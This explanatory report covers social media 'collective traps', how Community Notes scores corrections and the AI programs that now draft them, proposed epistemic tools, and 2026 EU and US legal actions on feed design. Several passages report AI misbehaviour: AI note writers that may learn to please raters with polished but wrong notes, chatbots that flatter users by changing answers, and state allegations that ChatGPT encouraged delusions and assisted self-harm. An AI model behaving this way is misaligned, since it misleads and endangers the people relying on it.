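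In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Some choices could lead to real payments, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average answers of each platform's users.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and others carry on | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
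| The student quits after the others have been asked to quit for money | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students quit, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore be $24 better off if nobody at their college used it, but $55 worse off if they quit alone, so they stay. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

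Not everyone is in the trap, but *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. Among those who wished the platform away but kept using it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The students in the study did not want to get rid of map apps, so the result doesn't simply reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

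The dollar figures are less certain than the pattern. About half of the people who started the surveys declined to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may like these platforms less than most people. The mass switch-off would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a college signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts that the switch-off would happen probably didn't create the trap.

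A time limit can help someone who scrolls longer than they intended, but it can't bring their friends back to the places where they used to talk. Friends who agree to quit together may be tempted to break the pact, since the $39 in the second row suggests that many students would still want to use TikTok after their classmates had been asked to leave. Companies also gain by making life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles that some teenagers dread.

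### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Some tools give readers better information without asking them to leave the platform. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short corrections to posts on X, usually with a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If enough people who usually disagree rate a note helpful, everyone who sees the post also sees the note.

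Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind this:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater's generosity and the note's helpfulness are "intercepts", which raise or lower the predicted rating regardless of anyone's politics. The viewpoints are positions on a line through zero. Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's gives a positive number when they are on the same side of zero and a negative number when they are on opposite sides (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party.

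Suppose the council's supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and its critics −1, the baseline is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. Two volunteers write notes on the developer video. One quotes the inspection report and the other calls the video's maker a liar. The ratings below are invented.

| | Quotes the report | Calls the maker a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 supporters | 0.9 | 1.0 |
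| Average rating from 10 critics | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For the first note, helpfulness plus viewpoint is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and helpfulness minus viewpoint is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so helpfulness is 0.5 and viewpoint is 0.1. A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear, so the first note qualifies and the second doesn't, even though the second has the higher average rating. The system labels a note unhelpful if its helpfulness is −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" if it falls between the two thresholds.

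The real system also pulls each note's helpfulness towards zero until enough ratings come in. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this works much like adding nine imaginary ratings that count as zero:

published score = helpfulness × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

With ten ratings, the first note would score only 0.26. It would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Needing so many ratings makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few volunteers see. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed the core system's other checks and were still waiting. About a third would have qualified if further ratings had resembled those they already had. A note on a video about one town's pool could easily fail for this reason.

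### Effective but late

The best evidence that notes slow the spread of false posts comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared.

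Once a note appeared, further reposts fell by 46% and further views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of reposts would have happened before the note arrived. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 53%. Most posts received their notes later than that, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

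Notes also seem to change what people believe, at least at first. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, notes that the algorithm rated highly made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. They measured agreement immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long a correction lasts.

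Laprevotte cites figures showing that readers see only about 9% of the notes volunteers write, on average 26 hours after the post. Fortune (2025) reports a different study's average of 14 days for notes that went live in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Very late notes can raise such averages a great deal. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that half of the notes that got a verdict did so within about six hours of being written, but that leaves out the time between the post and the note.

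Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past ratings, this would have added nearly 36,000 notes over about ten months and shown the typical shared note 0.9 hours earlier. Faster publication would make good notes harder to suppress, but it would also make bad ones easier to promote. In simulated attacks, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts working together could force through 17.7%, up from 4.0%.

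### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write notes, which human volunteers still rate. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which runs the programme. Their own AI writer looks for posts that users have questioned, researches them on the web, drafts several notes and discards those it predicts will fail. It also deletes published drafts that get poor early ratings. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that readers saw while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

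R Street found that between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers and people choose different posts, which could explain part of the gap. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI notes appeared less often (13% compared with 18%), largely because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

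Individual raters nevertheless preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. None of these groups scored the AI notes lower, but the uneven gain is a concern for a system that depends on agreement between left and right.

Speed has since improved. Miller and colleagues report that when their AI writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the AI writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting drafts it later deleted. People still write notes on posts that AI misses. In June, 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

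None of these comparisons measures accuracy directly. Medical professionals judged at least 97% of the notes they checked about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but that study came out before AI writers joined. An AI writer that learns from past ratings learns what raters find helpful, which could include a neutral tone and an impressive list of sources. Raters would have to open the links to catch a well-written mistake.

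Relying on a few writers is another risk. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If those accounts use similar models, they may miss the same falsehoods. Human judgement remains the safeguard, but volunteers may be losing interest. Indicator also reported that the share of new authors who wrote again within four months fell from 67% among those who started in January 2024 to 54% in a later group. That decline began before AI writers arrived, so they can't be its only cause.

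### Five tools on the drawing board

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagines what similar tools could do across the internet. The table applies its five ideas to the pool story.

| Tool | What it could do for Dana | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on any page | Show the inspection report beside an article about the pool | Works on X and is spreading to other platforms; no field results for the whole web |
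| Rhetoric highlighting | Underline "everyone knows who is behind this" as an insinuation | Software can rate text for such features, but there is no smooth reading tool |
| Reliability tracking | Show how often the video's maker has been right about the council | Forethought mentions early prototypes but names none |
| Provenance tracing | Follow the claim of a sale back to its first source | A design, with some parts that could be built separately |
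| Tests of models' epistemic conduct | Show which chatbots change their answer to please her | Researchers already test for sycophancy; broader public rankings remain a proposal |

Only the first has strong evidence from ordinary use, and that evidence comes from one platform. Forethought estimates that a good AI note costs between one and ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Checking everything one person reads costs much more. Someone reading for an hour covers about 600 sentences. Five model queries per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per query, would use 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps far more.

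False alarms may be a bigger obstacle to rhetoric highlighting than cost. Suppose 30 of those 600 sentences are misleading, and the tool catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. Of its 84 flags, 57 would be wrong, or about two-thirds. Readers would soon ignore it or, worse, start to distrust honest writers. Writers could use the same tool more easily, since a wrong flag would only make them reread a sentence in their draft.

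Provenance tracing looks more promising for stories like Dana's. If fourteen videos and three local news articles all trace back to one misread line in the council's minutes, she has only one source, even though she seems to have seventeen. The tool could show her that without judging anyone's tone or motives. It would work less well on claims that cite nothing, and if the AI made a mistake at one link, every later link could be wrong too.

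A reliability score needs a record of past statements, which a resident with her first popular video doesn't have. Public figures do, but they could raise their scores by making only safe predictions or deleting bad ones. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and rewarding interesting claims as well as correct ones. It expects most of the benefit to come from changed behaviour, because people have less to gain from lying when they know others can easily check what they say. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with tools like these.

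### A filter of one's own

A personal filter would screen a feed according to its user's wishes. SwitchTube, a simple version, lets people switch YouTube's recommendations on or off. An AI filter could also remove cliffhangers, summarise a fourteen-part series in one paragraph, or hold back council news until the weekend. The reranking experiments on X used much the same technology, but the researchers chose what to demote, so the results don't show how people would use a filter they controlled.

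Dana might use her filter badly. If she already believes in the secret sale and asks for "no more council propaganda", the filter could hide the repair notice. She would then hear mostly facts that support her belief, much like the user of a flattering chatbot. In *Project ideas*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden warns that people may ask AI assistants to protect them from views that they find reprehensible but that may be correct, and might then never change their minds. He also worries that some communities would pressure their members to use such filters.

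People have always avoided opponents' newspapers, and most still hear other views from colleagues or relatives. A filter that also covers search results, messages and chatbot answers goes further, because its user may never learn what is missing. But Finnveden's "permanently" is right only if nothing outside the filter gets through and the user never switches it off. That seems unlikely for most people today, but more likely for someone whose whole community uses the same filter.

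A safer filter would screen arguments by how they work, not by which side they support. Finnveden points to a method by Tom Davidson for training AI to recognise arguments that persuade people regardless of whether their conclusions are true, which are the arguments that capture people. The filter could also keep a list of everything it hid and show its owner a random sample each week. Dana would still have to read the sample, but she could discover that the repair notice existed.

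### Trust, skill and demand

Any tool that people rely on can mislead them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early tool becomes popular, recommends itself over its rivals and stays in use after better ones appear. Without feedback, users may not notice a tool's mistakes, as Jones and colleagues' experiment showed. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit. X already publishes Community Notes' ratings and scoring code, which allowed Laprevotte to test another rule on the ratings.

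People may also lose skills they no longer practise. If a tool checks every source for Dana, she may get worse at checking sources herself, and then have no way to tell when the tool is wrong. Forethought raises this worry but offers no measurements. Researchers could test it by giving a random group a checking tool for six months, taking it away, and comparing how well that group and a control group judge unfamiliar claims. A tool that explains its reasons might improve people's skills, as prebunking tries to do.

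Low demand for these tools may be the hardest problem. In the Wellspent trial, 78% of the intervention group chose to keep using the app into the third week, but they had volunteered for a study about using their phones less. Viewers who are enjoying the pool series have little reason to install a tool that interrupts it, and those who trust the series most would probably be the last to do so. Community Notes avoids this problem because its corrections appear beneath a post whether or not readers ask for them.

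Forethought suggests building other tools into browsers and platforms in the same way, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. Most people benefit from weather forecasts without looking at satellite data. Similarly, a reporter at the town's newspaper could use a provenance tracer to find the misread line in the minutes, and Dana could read about it the next morning without installing anything.

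## What can laws and courts make platforms change?

A law can protect people who never install a tool, by making companies change the product itself. European regulators and American courts both tried this in 2026. The European regulators asked companies to change what their feeds reward, but none of those changes was binding by November. The American cases led to very large payments but left the way feeds rank content mostly unchanged.

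### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health and public debate, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system. The law firm Slaughter and May calls this a system of self-incrimination, because a company has to explain why its product is dangerous, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides whether it has done enough.

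Article 38 also requires these companies to offer a version of each feed that doesn't use profiling, or what the company has inferred about a user. If Dana lived in the EU, she could switch to a feed that ignored the software's guesses about her taste for council scandals. But most people keep the default, and switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed did not detectably change their political attitudes.

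TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows how little a self-assessment can reveal. TikTok accepts that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if each video follows its rules, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). It tries to break up such runs but doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. It also gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes extended use, repeated content and dangerous challenges, and lowers that category's risk from "medium-high" to "medium" after counting its safeguards.

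Part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, removals don't show whether TikTok still serves people a fifth video in a row on a theme its rules allow. A better measure would be how often someone who watches one sad video gets several more in the same session, with and without the safeguard.

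### The Commission's case against three feeds

The European Commission issued three preliminary findings about feed design in 2026: *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists the changes the Commission wants under the third.

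| Date | Service | Main objection | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations "less engagement-oriented" |
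| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos that can harm through repetition | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

In the first two cases, the Commission said that people can easily dismiss the companies' time-management tools and that both companies had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night.

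The November case deals most directly with how the feed is ranked. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) relays officials' account of the investigation. With help from psychologists and other experts, the officials analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They concluded that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change a feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

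Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second Dana is likely to watch, and subtracts 20 points if she has said she isn't interested in the topic. A pool video, which she has said she doesn't want but would watch for 60 seconds, scores 40. A swimming lesson, which she would watch for 30 seconds, scores 30 and loses. Without viewing time, the pool video scores −20 and the lesson scores 0, so her stated preference decides the ranking. Dropping viewing time would remove the signal people control least, but TikTok also learns from likes, so a teenager who likes videos about loneliness would still get more of them and could still end up in a rabbit hole.

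### Provisional findings and slow decisions

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's provisional case and carries no penalty. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing. After consulting a board of national regulators, the Commission may issue a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok disputes the findings, calling February's "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*) and November's "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). It says it already gives users direct control over what they see. Meta has the same right to reply to the July findings.

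The November finding was the fifth against TikTok, and the company has yet to face far-reaching consequences, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). However, the Commission closed the advertising transparency part of the case in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames the delay on the law requiring regulators to prove that a company fell short of a standard nobody has clearly defined. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) goes further and calls the legal basis of the July finding "contestable". Clear rules would answer both criticisms, but companies could follow them to the letter and still find other ways to keep people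 scrolling.

### New Mexico's verdict and order

In the United States, the pressure on platforms came mainly from lawsuits. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. The next day, a California jury awarded $6 million after finding Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a young user (Techdirt, *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, 2026).

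New Mexico then asked a judge to treat Meta's platforms as a public nuisance, a doctrine states have used against polluted water and lead paint. Its attorney general had said he would seek changes to the algorithms, according to Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days*. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its platforms for engagement in ways that harmed teenagers (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 6 August 2026). He cited a 2023 internal Meta presentation that described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on algorithms, said Meta could instead ask users more often what they value and measure that value over longer periods.

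The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it to treat young people. But he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", according to the order quoted in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026). He also left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators. He had authority over only one company, so ordering Meta to change those features could have put it at an unreasonable disadvantage. Such an order might also have conflicted with federal law and the constitutional protection of free speech.

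PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, along with warnings and restrictions on chatbots. Ninety hours is about three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users. Meta must also stop recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected with. This changes what the software may recommend but not what it is designed to maximise. The measures cover only New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

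The court's finding of harm is not a settled scientific result. One expert estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He relied on a state survey and earlier research, and adjusted for other influences the survey had recorded. But unhappy teenagers may use social media more for reasons no survey recorded, and adjustment can't rule that out.

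### The $17 billion settlement

Later in August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in a case that could have cost it more than $1 trillion, according to *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Soon after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children to settle the claims of 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta denied wrongdoing, and as of 28 August the deal still needed the judge's approval (Fortune, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, 2026).

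About $5 billion of the total depends on Meta's rivals accepting comparable obligations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*. This condition partly addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about burdening only one company. It could also help teenagers who stay on an app only because their friends do, since they would lose less if the same limits applied to everyone they know.

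Meta's teen social media settlement includes time limits, night-time restrictions, age checks, changes to some engagement features and an independent auditor. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding (Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, objects that attention-maximising feeds remain on by default. Internal Meta data showed that some of its optional safety tools were adopted by fewer than 2% of young users, and that fewer than 1% of young users in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision, so very few teenagers would probably use a safer feed if they had to look for it.

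### The states and ChatGPT

States are also suing over chatbots. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

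No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the states win, a court could order warnings or age checks, but these would leave the causes of flattery in place. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a ranking formula is the reward that shapes its answers during training. A court could target that reward by legally requiring the sycophancy tests OpenAI has already promised.

New Mexico's order already bars Meta's chatbots from romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, but it doesn't change what the chatbots are rewarded for. Bot Mutiny reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI will therefore have to assess the risks created by the design of its service, which could raise questions about what ChatGPT is rewarded for.

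### Can a court regulate design without regulating speech?

Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, thinks the March verdicts endanger free expression. Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Masnick argues that lawyers have found a way around it by suing over how a site presents posts. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, where every video shows paint drying. He thinks nobody would be addicted to it, so the harm comes from the content, and blaming the design is another way of blaming the content. He also fears that small forums could face the same lawsuits, because they have to sort their posts too.

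The New Mexico Department of Justice replies that it sued Meta for how Meta designed its products, not for publishing other people's posts. The judge accepted this distinction. The paint-drying example shows that design needs appealing content to do harm, but it doesn't rule out that design adds to the harm. If people watched less of the same videos with autoplay off, the difference would be due to the design.

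The reply works less well for ranking, because ranking is choosing what to show. Still, some ranking rules are more neutral than others. A ban on using viewing time would treat the developer video and the swimming lesson alike, but a duty to break up harmful runs of videos requires someone to decide which lawful themes are harmful. There are medical grounds for including extreme dieting, but a government could use the same power against a run of videos criticising it. Restricting the signals a feed can use would therefore threaten free expression less than restricting its themes.

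The DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large services, which partly addresses the worry about small forums. But liability for harmful design in American courts has no size threshold.

### Protecting minors, and everyone else

Dana is an adult, so the American remedies would hardly change her feed, even though the best estimates of how much people overuse social media come from studies of adults. One defence of starting with children is that the courts had evidence about teenagers, whose judgement is still developing, and a judge can only remedy harm proved in the case.

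But a rule for minors also affects adults, because a platform has to find out who is a minor. Lawfare warns that the settlement's age checks require information about every user and so threaten online anonymity. The settlement is meant to limit the data companies collect, but users can't verify what a company does with it. Turning off autoplay by default for everyone would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to prove their age.

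The Commission's findings cover vulnerable adults as well as minors, but Dittmer observes that most EU governments have recently turned towards banning teenagers from social media. She sees this as regulating children instead of companies.

### Which measures reach the ranking objective?

| Measure | Does it change what the ranking rewards? | What else it changes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
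| DSA's feed without profiling | Only for users who choose it | Use of personal data | In force |
| February and July findings | Perhaps, but they name no new objective | Scrolling, autoplay, breaks | Preliminary |
| November finding on TikTok | Yes, by dropping viewing time | User controls, testing | Preliminary |
| EU's proposed KIDS Act | Partly, and only for children | Not yet settled | Proposed |
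| New Mexico order | No | Hours, age checks, warnings, contact with adults | Meta plans to appeal |
| Multistate settlement | Not in the default feed | Hours, age checks, audits | Agreed, subject to court approval |

The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, according to Bot Mutiny. The word "solely" could make the rule very weak, because a company might comply by adding one survey question and giving it a tiny weight. A requirement that rankings be "less engagement-oriented" would also be hard to enforce without a way to measure it. A regulator could require platforms to show that a new ranking raised the share of users who say they were glad they watched.

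Even full compliance would mainly protect people's time and mental health. Article 34 also covers risks to elections and public debate, but none of the three findings on feed design concerns false beliefs. TikTok could stop counting viewing time, and Dana could still believe in the secret land sale because she liked the videos about it. A law requiring feeds to favour accurate posts would have to give someone the power to decide what is accurate, and the free-speech objection to that is much stronger than the one to banning autoplay.
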